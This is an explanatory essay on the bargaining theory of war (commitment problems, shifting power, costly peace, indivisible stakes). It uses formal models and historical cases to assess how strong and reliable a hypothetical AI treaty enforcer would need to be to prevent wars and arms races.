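# Whether an impartial machine enforcer would remove the commitment problems behind arms races and war

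## Why states fight when both would gain from a settlement

In international relations, the bargaining theory of war explains war as a failed negotiation. Two states that both want the same land, money or influence can fight over it or divide it. Because fighting kills people and destroys property, both sides would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division the war produces. Bargaining theorists argue that states fail to reach such agreements partly because no higher authority can make them keep their word. If so, a third party able to enforce agreements (an enforcer) should make some wars and arms races unnecessary. Some writers on artificial intelligence now argue that a machine could be that enforcer.

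*Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), gave the theory its best-known form. Fearon asked why two rational governments would ever fight each other if each acted as a single decision-maker and took all its country's losses into account. He therefore set aside two familiar explanations of war: that leaders are irrational, and that leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He thought the second very important in practice. His question is also the right place to start when assessing an enforcer, because a better way of keeping agreements should help most where both sides want an agreement worth keeping.

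### The bargaining range

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy 0.2 of the prize's value and leave 0.8 for the winner. The expected value of war to each state is therefore half of 0.8, or 0.4, and neither will settle for less. If they settle, they can divide the full 1, so any division that gives the first state between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both better off than fighting. This set of divisions is the bargaining range, and its width equals the 0.2 that war would destroy.

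Fearon states the result generally. Let *p* be state A's chance of winning, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the costs of war to A and B. War is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, so both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. (In the example, *p* is 0.5 and each side's cost is 0.1.) A change in relative strength moves this range but does not eliminate it. If A's chance of winning were 0.8, A's share would be between 0.7 and 0.9, leaving B between 0.1 and 0.3. A peaceful settlement need not be fair under this theory, because its terms depend on what each side could take by force.

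Two states can both expect to profit from a war and still do better by settling. Branislav Slantchev's lecture notes *Causes of War* (2005) give the example of a territory worth $10 billion. State A has a 65% chance of winning a war over it, and fighting would cost A $2 billion and state B $1 billion. A therefore expects to gain $4.5 billion by fighting, and B expects to gain $2.5 billion. These amounts add up to only $7 billion, so a settlement could give each state what it expects from war and leave $3 billion to share.

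The result rests on three assumptions. First, each side must have a true probability of winning, even if nobody knows it exactly. Second, leaders must like a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. If they prefer the guaranteed half, the range is wider and exists even when war costs them nothing. Third, the prize must be divisible enough that some feasible settlement falls inside the range. Fearon thinks none of these assumptions is especially restrictive, though he allows that Hitler may have preferred the gamble.

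### Three ways a settlement can fail

If a bargaining range nearly always exists, an explanation of war has to show why the sides cannot find a settlement within it or cannot keep to one. Fearon finds three explanations that logically meet this requirement: private information, inability to commit, and indivisible stakes.

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. In the example, suppose each state thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then values war at 0.6, so their demands add up to 1.2, more than the whole prize, and no division can satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each gains by lying. A state that seems stronger or more determined than it is gets a better deal, so its rival discounts whatever it announces. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate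 threats against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Sometimes a state also cannot reveal the truth without losing an advantage. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its chief of staff put the odds of winning at fifty-fifty, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese could hardly have corrected them without explaining how they planned to fight.

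A government that knows it is unsure of its opponent's strength may still choose to risk war. Slantchev changes his example so that A sees a 30% chance that B is strong and would lose $1 billion by fighting, and a 70% chance that B is weak and would lose $4 billion. A can ensure peace by asking for $7.5 billion of the territory, which even a strong B would accept. If A instead asks for all of it, a weak B would give way and a strong B would fight, for an expected return of $8.35 billion. Because this is more than $7.5 billion, A demands everything and accepts a 30% chance of war. A strong B cannot persuade A to ask for less by saying it is strong, because a weak B would say the same.

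The second explanation is a commitment problem. Both sides prefer some settlement to war, and both know this, but the settlement fails because at least one of them would later have reason to break it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live and let live than risk a gunfight. Without an effective sheriff, they may be unable to keep the peace. In many settings, people who expect to meet again keep their agreements if they put enough weight on later payoffs (a long "shadow of the future"), because a cheat can expect retaliation. This does not help the gunslingers, because a dead man cannot retaliate.

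States are in the gunslingers' position when striking first brings a large advantage. In the earlier example, the prize is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1. If whichever state attacks first has a 65% chance of winning, attacking first is worth 0.55 to either state. A settlement would have to give each at least 0.55 to keep both from attacking, but there is only 1 to share. An even split would still be better for both than a war in which both attack at once, which is worth 0.4 to each. But because they cannot bind themselves to the split, either may start a pre-emptive war to gain the advantage of striking first. Fearon doubts that this problem has often caused a war by itself. The European powers had lived at peace with the same weapons until July 1914. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of settlements both sides would prefer to war and make other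 problems harder to solve.

Fearon gives more weight to preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to grow weaker relative to its rival. Even if it expects no attack, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, when the rising state can demand more and get it. The rising state would promise restraint to avoid a war while it is still weak, but once it is strong it will have no reason to keep the promise. Neither side has misread the other's character or intentions. Robert Powell later derived a general condition for how large and fast such a shift must be to cause war. A related problem arises when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary to the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns believed he would use the improved position to press them for more.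 The two countries went to war, though on Fearon's reading both clearly wanted to avoid it.

The third explanation is an indivisible stake, a good that the parties cannot or will not split. If the prize worth 1 must go whole to one side, the loser gets 0, which is worse than the 0.4 that war offers. Fearon's example is the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which set off the Franco-Prussian War. He finds this explanation the least convincing of the three, because states can usually trade one issue for another, take turns, draw lots or pay each other, as the United States paid France for Louisiana and Russia for Alaska. When leaders rule out these options, he suspects the reason is domestic politics more than the nature of the stake. Slantchev adds that leaders may declare a stake indivisible as a tactic to make the other side give way, and that the tactic fails badly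 when both sides use it.

### Anarchy and the security dilemma

In this literature, anarchy means the absence of an authority that can police agreements between states. Kenneth Waltz, an influential theorist of international politics, wrote in 1959 that war occurs because nothing prevents it. Fearon agrees that nothing prevents war, but argues that this explains only why states can fight, and not why they would choose something so destructive when better bargains exist. In his account, anarchy matters when a state would have an incentive to break a deal and nobody can punish it for doing so. Ending anarchy with an enforcer would therefore bear directly on the commitment problem, but much less obviously on his other two explanations for war.

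Anarchy also contributes to arms races through the security dilemma. Robert Jervis (1978) defines the dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* as a situation in which many of the means by which a state makes itself more secure leave other states less secure. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy large enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and seize their trade. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British correctly saw it as a weapon aimed at them, but they often overlooked that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

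Jervis reproduces a British memorandum of 1903 in which W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money. Nicholson therefore recommended building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, which would have saved both of them the expense.

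Jervis compares such situations to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. He observes that each player would willingly give up the power to cheat if the others did too. An enforcer could make that possible. Jervis also stresses that leaders cannot bind their successors. A government content with the status quo may be replaced by one that is not, and its neighbours arm with that in mind.

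An arms race need not lead to war. Fearon objects that the usual account, in which one state arms and another attacks out of fear, leaves out the step that needs explaining. If the first state foresaw the attack, we need to know why it did not bargain. If it did not, the cause was a miscalculation, and we need to know why diplomacy could not correct it. Arming is still costly, and the costs do not depend on mistrust of the other side's motives. In the model in Fearon's later paper, *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), arming to deter an attack lowers the value a state places on the existing peace. This makes it a greater threat to its rival, which must then arm too. An enforcer that made disarmament safe could therefore save a great deal even between states that would never have fought.

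### The case for a machine enforcer

The argument for giving this role to an AI system starts from the fact that people within a state sign contracts with strangers because courts and police enforce them. States have sometimes built such an authority over themselves. The American states handed control of their armed forces to a federal government, and members of the European Union gave up parts of their sovereignty. Rival great powers have never done this. They had no institution they could all trust with enough force to restrain each of them, because control of human institutions changes and the people who run them have loyalties.

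Proponents argue that a machine in control of weapons could follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely. Rivals could then give up their hard power, their capacity to coerce others by force, in exchange for guaranteed shares of whatever they care about. A rising state could commit now to how it will act once it is stronger, so a declining state would have no reason to attack while it still could. Proponents expect small agreements to come first and grow into larger ones, because every party would rather settle the balance of power permanently than leave it open to challenge. Related proposals would bind AI agents to the terms of a treaty without giving them control of the weapons.

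Proponents concede that the argument is speculative and faces several difficulties. Inspecting a system's internal parameters does not reveal how it will behave, and any method of checking it must itself be checked. Rapid progress in AI could shift power between states faster than before, which would make commitment problems worse in the meantime. Critics fear that as the stakes rise, a state unsure of winning the race would start a war before negotiations finished. Settlements also reflect relative power, so a permanent settlement would preserve the distribution of power on the day it was signed, along with the aims of whoever held power then.

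### What an enforcer would have to do

An enforcer has four jobs. It has to find out whether a state has built the missiles or moved the troops it promised not to. It has to judge whether what the state did counts as a breach, which is hard when the same fleet can guard merchant ships and blockade a port. It has to punish a breach heavily enough to leave the state worse off than if it had complied. Finally, it has to last, so that a promise made today still binds when power has shifted and the leaders who signed it have gone.

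Observation and punishment can partly substitute for each other. If the two states that could each get 0.55 by striking first have agreed to split the prize evenly, breaking the agreement gains the attacker 0.05. When the enforcer is certain to identify the attacker, any penalty above 0.05 removes the temptation. When it identifies only half of all attackers, the penalty has to exceed 0.1. But observation can't make up for a lack of persistence. A guarantor that may be gone in ten years does little to reassure a declining state worried about the next twenty. The case for a machine looks strongest on persistence, at least in theory, because every human guarantor is subject to the change of leaders and minds that Jervis describes.

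Impartiality, trust and strength are separate qualities in an enforcer. An enforcer is impartial if it applies the same rule in the same way whoever breaks it, trusted if the parties believe it will do so, and strong if it can impose the penalty on the most powerful of them, including one that has just won a war. An impartial enforcer may be too weak to impose the penalty, or may be strong enough but fail to keep the peace because one party wrongly believes the other has bribed it. Impartiality also doesn't make the terms fair, since a machine could impartially apply a treaty that gives one side 90% of what is in dispute and the other 10%.

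Before asking whether anyone could build such a machine, or whether governments would accept it, we can ask which wars and arms races would remain if it detected every breach, judged it correctly, could punish any state and never lapsed. Better engineering could not prevent those. For the rest, the next question is how far a real machine, and real governments, would fall short of this ideal.

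## Models of shifting power and arms races

Fearon described commitment problems in three settings: a state that fears its own decline, a state that gains by striking first, and a dispute over territory that gives its holder more power. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed that one condition explains war in all three. A state that doesn't fight now will face a stronger opponent later, and nothing holds that opponent to the terms it offers now. Powell's condition specifies how large the change in strength must be to cause a war, and the same calculation gives the strength an enforcer would need to prevent it.

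Powell assumed that each state knows everything about the other's strength and aims, which separates the commitment problem from the information problem. He thought formal work had relied too heavily on the information problem. In the usual models of private information, a state that learned the truth about its opponent would always concede whatever it took to avoid war. Britain in the 1930s instead made larger and larger concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's aims, and resolved to fight as it became more certain of them. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he could see no way of accommodating him. Long civil wars are also hard to explain by a lack of information. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time both sides usually know each other's capabilities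 well. A way of enforcing promises might have ended such wars, but better information alone would not have.

### When a shift in power defeats bargaining

Two states, a rising state R and a declining state D, divide a prize worth 1 every year, forever. Either can fight at any time, and the winner permanently takes the whole prize, less the fraction that war destroys. Neither can commit to future divisions. A payoff next year is worth *δ* times as much as the same payoff this year, where *δ* is close to 1 for patient states. The whole stream of prizes is worth *V* = 1/(1 − *δ*).

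Let *M*<sub>R</sub>(0) and *M*<sub>D</sub>(0) be what R and D could each expect from fighting this year, and *M*<sub>R</sub>(1) what R could expect from fighting next year, once it is stronger. To keep D from attacking now, R must offer it at least *M*<sub>D</sub>(0). R can hand over the whole of this year's prize, which is worth 1. It can also promise D a share of later prizes, but D will not believe a promise that leaves R with less than *M*<sub>R</sub>(1), because R could get that much by fighting. The most that R can credibly promise from next year on is therefore *V* − *M*<sub>R</sub>(1). D attacks if

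*M*<sub>D</sub>(0) > 1 + *δ*[*V* − *M*<sub>R</sub>(1)].

Because 1 + *δV* equals *V*, we can rearrange this and subtract *M*<sub>R</sub>(0) from both sides to get Powell's condition:

*δM*<sub>R</sub>(1) − *M*<sub>R</sub>(0) > *V* − [*M*<sub>R</sub>(0) + *M*<sub>D</sub>(0)].

The left side measures how much R's position improves from one year to the next. The right side is the surplus, the value the two states would save by not fighting. Bargaining fails when this yearly shift in power is larger than the surplus.

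In the running example, where war destroys 0.2 of the prize, fighting at even odds is worth 0.4 a year to each state. If R's chance of winning rises to 0.8 next year, fighting will then be worth 0.64 a year to R, and R will never leave D more than 0.36. The best offer D can get is therefore the whole prize this year and 0.36 in every later year. Fighting now would give it 0.4 a year. By accepting the offer instead of fighting, D gains 0.6 in the first year and loses 0.04 in each year after that. If D gave all years equal weight, 15 years of losses would cancel the gain. With discounting, D prefers to fight if *δ* is above 0.9375, that is, if it discounts the future by less than about 6.7% a year.

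For very patient states, the condition for D to fight simplifies to *Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*, where *Δ* is the rise in R's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. Here 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which exceeds 0.2, so D fights. Equivalently, *Δ* must exceed *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 0.25 in this example. This threshold rises quickly as war becomes more destructive. It would be 0.5 if war destroyed a third of the prize, and no shift would be large enough if war destroyed half.

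The speed of the shift matters because a slower shift gives the rising state more time to give away everything it has while it is still weak. If R's chance of winning took ten years to reach 0.8, R could give D the full prize in each of those years. D would then prefer to fight at the start only if it discounted the future by less than about 0.65% a year.

On this account the declining state starts the war, and the rising state wants to put it off. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War. Powell's evidence on Hitler suggests a partial answer, which is that a state can be rising now and still expect to decline later. In November 1937 Hitler told a conference that Germany's relative military strength would peak between 1943 and 1945, and that it had to win more territory by then.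 This does not explain why Germany attacked Poland as early as 1939. Powell thinks Hitler forced that crisis because he expected Britain to back down, as it had over Czechoslovakia. To prevent this war, an enforcer would have had to deter the rising state from attacking, which is different from holding it to its promises.

### First strikes and strategic ground

The same condition covers pre-emptive war. In the earlier example, whichever state attacked first had a 0.65 chance of winning, an advantage of 0.15 over even odds, so no settlement would keep both from attacking. There is also no such settlement if war destroys a fifth of the prize instead of reducing each side's payoff by a fixed 0.1. Attacking first is then worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 a year to either state, so the two would need 1.04 between them, more than the whole prize of 1.

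Power shifts here even though neither army changes. If D attacks, R has a 0.35 chance of winning, which is worth 0.28 a year to R. If D negotiates instead, R can attack first, which is worth 0.52 a year. D's restraint therefore improves R's position by 0.24, more than the 0.2 surplus from avoiding war. These are the same figures as in the preventive war. The bargaining range disappears once the attacker's chance of winning exceeds 0.625.

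Powell stresses that a bargain better than war still exists. The two states could draw lots for the prize with the same odds as a war, and each would expect to do better than by fighting because the lottery destroys nothing. But they have no way to make the loser accept the result. He makes the same argument about stakes that states cannot divide.

Fearon showed in a 1996 model that a state can give up territory without war even when the territory is itself a source of power, as the Golan Heights were in 1967, as long as small concessions shift power only slightly. One state keeps demanding a little more, and each demand leaves the other indifferent between conceding and fighting, so it concedes every time and no war occurs.

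War becomes possible when a small concession makes power jump, as it might when a border moves across a mountain pass. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size was enough to start a war between very patient states. This result would be alarming because rivers and ridges are common. Powell traced it partly to the assumption that war has a fixed cost, which becomes trivial beside an endless stream of prizes. If war instead destroys a fraction *d* of the whole stream, he finds that the jump must reach *d*/(1 − *d*), or 0.25 with the numbers used here. He thinks jumps of that size are less plausible.

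His appendix qualifies this finding. The threshold applies when the state that has to make the concession can keep the whole surplus from peace. If the state making the demands takes the surplus, even a small jump can cause war. Suppose that giving up a pass would raise the opponent's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.55. If a state conceded the pass and then received only what it could win by fighting, it would get 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 a year, so it would rather fight now for 0.4. An enforcer would need little strength to prevent this war. After the concession the opponent could expect only 0.44 from fighting, so it would not want to overturn a division that gave it 0.6 and left the other state 0.4.

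### How strong an enforcer must be

In the earlier example, R's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If R promised while weak to go on dividing the prize equally, the promise would satisfy D, which can get only 0.4 by fighting. But once R has grown, it could expect 0.64 a year from war, 0.14 more than it would get by keeping its word. An enforcer can remove this advantage by fighting on D's side or by making war more destructive for R. The promise holds if R's chance of winning falls to 0.625 or less, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. It also holds if R's chance stays at 0.8 but war destroys at least 0.375 of what it would win. A combination works too, such as a chance of 0.7 with destruction of about 0.29.

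Terms less generous to D need less enforcement. D will keep the peace for 0.4 a year, so R could keep 0.6, and the enforcer would only have to bring R's chance down from 0.8 to 0.75. In general, the further a settlement departs from what the parties could take by force, the stronger its enforcer has to be. (Whether R would agree to any of this is a separate matter.)

We need a rule to convert these chances into forces. Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* (2007) uses several such rules as illustrations. In one, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined wealth. If the same rule holds for armed forces, a chance of 0.8 means that R has 4 units of force to D's 1. An enforcer that joins D must then bring 1.4 units to hold R to an equal split, because R would have 4 of the 6.4 total units and so a 62.5% chance of winning. The table gives the force needed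 in other cases.

| R's forces | D's forces | Enforcer's force needed for an equal split | Enforcer's force needed for R to keep 0.6 and D 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1 | 3.8 | 1.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

When both states double their forces, the enforcer must double its own. When only R doubles, the enforcer must more than double its force, because D's contribution stays the same. An enforcer of fixed size will therefore eventually be unable to protect a declining state, and that state can foresee this. An enforcer with 1.4 units of force can no longer hold R to an equal split once R has more than 4. Once R has more than 7.2, D will receive less than the 0.4 a year it could have won by fighting at the start.

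These figures depend heavily on the rule for who wins. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, the richer side always wins. If the stronger side always won, the enforcer and D together would have to match R, which would take 3 units instead of 1.4. An enforcer could threaten R's economy instead of opposing its army, but it would then have to convince R that it would carry out the threat.

A weak enforcer can prevent a preventive war but leave the declining state, D, worse off, because it punishes any attacker. Suppose the enforcer has only 0.2 units in the year when R and D have 1 unit each. If D attacks, it has 1 of the 2.2 total units, and war is worth about 0.36 a year to it. Once R has 4 units, R can insist on about 0.62 a year, which leaves D about 0.38. D will keep the peace because 0.38 is more than 0.36, but it could have had 0.4 by fighting before the enforcer arrived.

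If both states cut their forces by nine-tenths, the force an enforcer needs falls from 1.4 units to 0.14. But hidden weapons matter more when declared forces are small. When each state has 1 unit, one that secretly builds another 0.3 raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to about 0.57. When each has 0.1, the same secret build raises its chance to 0.8, a large enough shift to cause a war. Fearon's later model of arming includes a related "war constraint", under which states can save money by limiting military competition only to the extent that this doesn't make war attractive. An enforcer could let them go further if it found hidden forces and acted before they were ready. It would have to inspect more closely and respond faster as the states disarmed.

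All these calculations treat war as a single gamble that one side wins outright. In *The Armed Peace*, however, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) count 67 of 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 that ended short of total military victory. They ask how fighting removes the commitment problem that caused the war if both states survive. In their model, war is a series of costly battles, and the states can negotiate before each one. A state that attacks while the other stands down runs no risk of collapse in that battle, so a surprise attack produces a large shift in power.

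Such a shift is necessary for war in their model but not sufficient. Peace can hold if each state would answer a surprise attack by fighting long enough to make the attack unprofitable. But after a surprise attack both states would rather settle quickly, so neither finds the other's threat of a long war credible. Peace becomes possible only after battles have used up so much that further fighting offers little gain, and by then the losses can exceed the value of the original prize. An enforcer could supply a credible threat, but only if it kept punishing the attacker after both sides had come to prefer a ceasefire. A machine following a fixed rule could do that, which would help deter attacks but would do great harm if the machine had blamed the wrong side.

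### When peace costs more than war

In the models so far, states pay nothing for their armies until they fight. When Powell adds the cost of arms, a state may attack to stop paying it. President Eisenhower considered this possibility in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the forces needed to deter a Soviet Union with a large nuclear arsenal. He apparently expected deterrence to work, but wrote that if the cost had to continue indefinitely, it would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". In that case, he wrote, the United States would have to consider starting a war at the most favourable moment.

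In Powell's model, two states together have resources worth 1 a year. They spend *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> on arms and consume the rest. After a war the winner has 1 − *d* a year and no rival left to arm against. A state can also build up its forces just before attacking. Let *g* be the difference between a state's chance of winning when it does this and its chance when its rival does. If the states are very patient, at least one of them prefers war when

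*d* < *m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *d*)*g*.

Peace can fail even if power does not shift over time. Suppose again that war destroys 0.2 and that *g* is zero. If each state spends 0.08 on arms, the two have 0.84 left between them in peace, which is more than the 0.8 that would survive a war, so peace can last. If each has to spend 0.12, they have only 0.76 left, and no division of it can give both of them the 0.4 they expect from fighting. An advantage in attacking can make peace fail at lower levels of spending. If each state spends 0.08 but *g* is 0.1, the right side of the condition rises to 0.24, and peace fails.

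If an enforcer makes complete disarmament safe and costs the two states a total of 0.05 a year, they have 0.95 to share, or 0.475 each. War would give each an expected 0.4, and the expensive armed peace would give each 0.38. States that were never going to fight also gain, since a pair spending 0.08 each on arms would go from 0.42 each to 0.475. Preventing the war doesn't require complete disarmament. If *g* is zero, the two states' total spending on arms and the enforcer only has to stay below 0.2.

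Andrew Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, calls this mechanism costly peace and argues that it explains the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States contained Iraq with sanctions, weapons inspections, no-fly zones and troops stationed nearby. These measures made an Iraqi nuclear weapon unlikely, but they became more burdensome. Ordinary Iraqis grew poorer, other countries evaded the sanctions, and American troops in the region faced a growing risk of terrorist attack. Meanwhile, Iraq's army decayed and American forces improved, so war looked less burdensome. In Coe's account, the United States invaded when it came to see containment as a greater burden than war.

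The United States needed containment because Iraq could not credibly promise that it would not seek nuclear weapons, or that it would not exploit them if it got them. The United States could not watch Iraq closely enough, or react quickly enough, to do without those promises. Coe points out that with perfect monitoring and an instant response, Iraq would have gained nothing by starting a weapons programme, and the United States would have needed neither containment nor war. This supports the case for an enforcer, though it sets a very high standard for detection and speed.

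Iraq is a less clear example of a pure commitment problem because it had temporarily abandoned its weapons programmes in the hope of getting sanctions lifted, while human sources falsely told American intelligence that its nuclear work continued. Better monitoring would have corrected this mistake as well as making a promise enforceable. Coe's explanation also depends on which burdens of containment one counts, which he lists as ranging from military deployments to unpopularity abroad. He allows that many more people, having seen the war's toll, would now prefer to have tolerated an Iraqi nuclear programme.

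His theory implies that penalties which prevent a war can leave both states worse off by their own reckoning. Suppose a third party threatens the two states that spend 0.12 each on arms with penalties that raise the loss from war to 0.3. War is now worth only 0.35 to each, so they stay at peace. But they keep spending on arms, which leaves each with 0.38 instead of the 0.4 it expected from fighting. Neighbouring countries and the people whom the war would have killed might judge the penalties differently. States that fully trusted the enforcer to defend them might disarm voluntarily, but Fearon's later model gives a reason to doubt this, because in it arms also influence how states settle their other disputes. An enforcer that forbids attacks may therefore have to limit arms as well.

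Some costs of peace lie outside arms control. Coe cites a model by Slantchev in which a state borrows to arm and may go to war because peace would require it to repay the debt. Coe also argues that the American War of Independence arose because Britain had begun to extract wealth from its colonies and the colonists expected it to take more. Extraction discourages people from producing, so it wastes value even when nobody fights. Trade, by contrast, makes peace more valuable. In the model in *On Trade and the Stability of (Armed) Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos 2019), a war with a clear winner makes later arming unnecessary but prevents the trade that a settlement would have allowed.

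### Leaders who gain from war

Even an enforcer that secured every treaty would leave one commitment problem, because the broken promise is between people in the same country. Powell illustrates this with a state divided into two factions. The ruling faction decides whether to fight and how to divide the country's share of the prize, but it must give the other faction a minimum share to prevent a coup or civil war. Suppose that minimum is 10%. The ruling faction has a 50% chance of staying in power if it settles, and a 90% chance if it fights and wins. If it loses the war, both factions get nothing.

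If the rulers settle for a share *x* of the prize, they are equally likely to stay in power and get 90% of it or lose power and get 10%, so they expect half of *x*. Suppose that if they fight, the odds are even, war destroys 0.2 of the prize, and victory raises their chance of staying in power to 90%. They then expect 0.5 × 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.328 from war, so they will refuse any settlement that gives the country less than 0.656. The other state expects 0.4 from war and will concede no more than 0.6, so the two states fight, even though the country as a whole would have gained from any settlement above 0.4. With these numbers, war follows whenever victory would raise the rulers' chance of staying in power by more than about 31 percentage points.

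The factions could avoid the war by making a deal. If the country settled for 0.5, the opposition could guarantee the rulers 0.328 whoever held power later, and keep 0.172 for itself, more than twice the 0.072 it expects from war. But an opposition that has taken power has no reason to give its defeated rivals more than the minimum, and the rulers know this. An enforcer of treaties between states could not enforce that promise unless it also protected fallen leaders from their successors, which would intrude more deeply into a country's politics than inspecting its missiles.

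Jackson and Morelli measure a similar conflict of interest by a leader's political bias, which is the leader's share of the country's gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs gains and losses as the country does. Suppose two equally rich countries have even chances of winning a war, which would cost each of them 10% of its wealth, and the winner would take half of the loser's original wealth. An unbiased leader would not attack. A leader with a bias above 1.4 would attack unless the other country paid for peace. If the other country's leader is unbiased, that leader would pay up to 10% of the country's wealth, the amount it expects to lose by fighting. This is enough to satisfy an aggressor with a bias of up to about 2.3. A leader who takes 10% of the gains and bears 4% of the losses has a bias of 2.5, so no payment that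 both leaders would accept can prevent the war.

In this model, payments can always prevent war between two unbiased leaders if treaties are binding, but the leaders may still fight if they are not. An enforcer is therefore most reliable between governments whose share of a war's losses matches their share of its gains. Jackson and Morelli suggest that democracies tend to be less biased, and offer this to explain why democracies rarely fight each other. But elected leaders can also be biased, for instance when a war would help them win re-election.

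Enforcement might encourage countries to choose biased leaders. In the model, citizens prefer an unbiased leader when countries cannot pay each other for peace. When they can, at least one country chooses a biased leader, because such a leader can extract more from the other side. This choice can lead to war if countries make it while unsure of each other's wealth and power. An enforcer makes payments for peace safer and so could strengthen the incentive to choose a biased leader, but the model cannot show by how much because it reduces politics to one decision-maker and one ratio. The ratio also suggests that penalties aimed at leaders personally could be useful. In the example above, a penalty that raised the leader's share of the losses from 4% to 5% would lower the bias from 2.5 to 2, and the other country could then afford to buy peace.

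## Stakes that cannot be divided or traded

In the models so far, two states can split the disputed prize in any proportion. A throne or a shrine may have to go whole to one side, and people often assume that even perfect enforcement would not stop wars over such things. Fearon doubted that indivisibility often causes wars, and gave examples of ways around it. Before the age of nationalism, princes bought, sold and partitioned land, and as late as 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Mafia families have apparently avoided internal wars by allocating construction contracts by lottery.

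Powell treated indivisibility, like first-strike advantages, as a commitment problem. If he is right, an enforcer should be able to remove indivisibility as a cause of war.

### A lottery in place of a war

Suppose a territory worth 1 must go entirely to state A or state B. A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war over it, B has a 0.4 chance, and war would destroy 0.2 of its value. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. If they draw lots with the same odds instead, nothing is destroyed, so A expects 0.6 and B expects 0.4. Any draw that gives A a chance between 0.48 and 0.68 is better for both states than war. This is the usual bargaining range, except that the states bargain over chances of getting the territory instead of shares of it. Powell shows that the same reasoning applies to any costly way of settling a dispute, and even to states that like to gamble, since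 war is a gamble too.

The loser of the draw would get nothing, but by fighting it could expect 0.32 if it is B or 0.48 if it is A. Either state would therefore go to war if it lost, and both know this beforehand, so the draw gains them nothing. Powell compares it to arbitration between two firms in a contract dispute. Arbitration saves both firms the cost of a trial, but not if the loser can ignore the ruling and go to court anyway.

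An enforcer that could hold the loser to the result would remove this cause of war. Detection would be easy, because a state can hardly seize a territory in secret, but punishment would have to be severe. If the territory could be split 0.6 to 0.4, neither state would gain by breaking the agreement, so they would need no enforcer. Restraining the loser of a draw takes a penalty above 0.48 if it is A, or above 0.32 if it is B. The loser has no share of the territory to forfeit, so the penalty has to fall on something else it values.

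An enforcer matters most when the award is permanent, because repeated draws need less enforcement. Suppose the territory yields 1 every year and the states draw again each year. If B loses this year, it can fight for 0.32 a year starting now, or wait for an expected 0.4 a year starting next year. It will wait if it values next year's payoff at least 0.8 times as much as this year's, and the same threshold applies to A. Fairly patient states could therefore sustain this arrangement without an enforcer, as long as a year in possession doesn't make the territory easier to hold.

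Powell's argument assumes that the two states agree on their odds of winning a war. If both are too optimistic, there may be no lottery that both would accept, and enforcing the result would not solve that information problem. But if the odds are common knowledge, an indivisible prize doesn't explain why the states fight. Anyone who thinks such a dispute would survive enforcement has to show that the states would refuse the lottery or that nobody could be strong enough to enforce it.

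### Why states rarely draw lots

Young (1994), in *Dividing the Indivisible*, lists eight ways to handle a good that loses much of its value when split: cut it up anyway, draw lots, take turns, hold it in common, give it up, sell it, compensate the loser, or award it to whoever has the best claim. He found that in practice people very rarely draw lots when the stakes are high. During the partition of India in 1947, an aide to the viceroy tossed a coin for twelve ceremonial carriages, and India won the six trimmed in gold. The Pakistani representative was already fuming, so the aide kept the one remaining item, a coachman's horn, instead of risking a second toss.

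Young also reports an Austrian poll about where to put a hazardous waste facility. 62% of respondents said it would be inappropriate to hold an equal-chance lottery among communities that were about equally suitable, while 93% approved of some form of compensation for the community chosen. Young attributes the rarity of lotteries to risk aversion. Risk aversion may explain why people prefer compensation to a lottery, but it can't explain why they would prefer a war to one, since a war is just as risky and destroys part of the prize. The poll is weak evidence about that choice because it didn't ask respondents to compare a lottery with a war.

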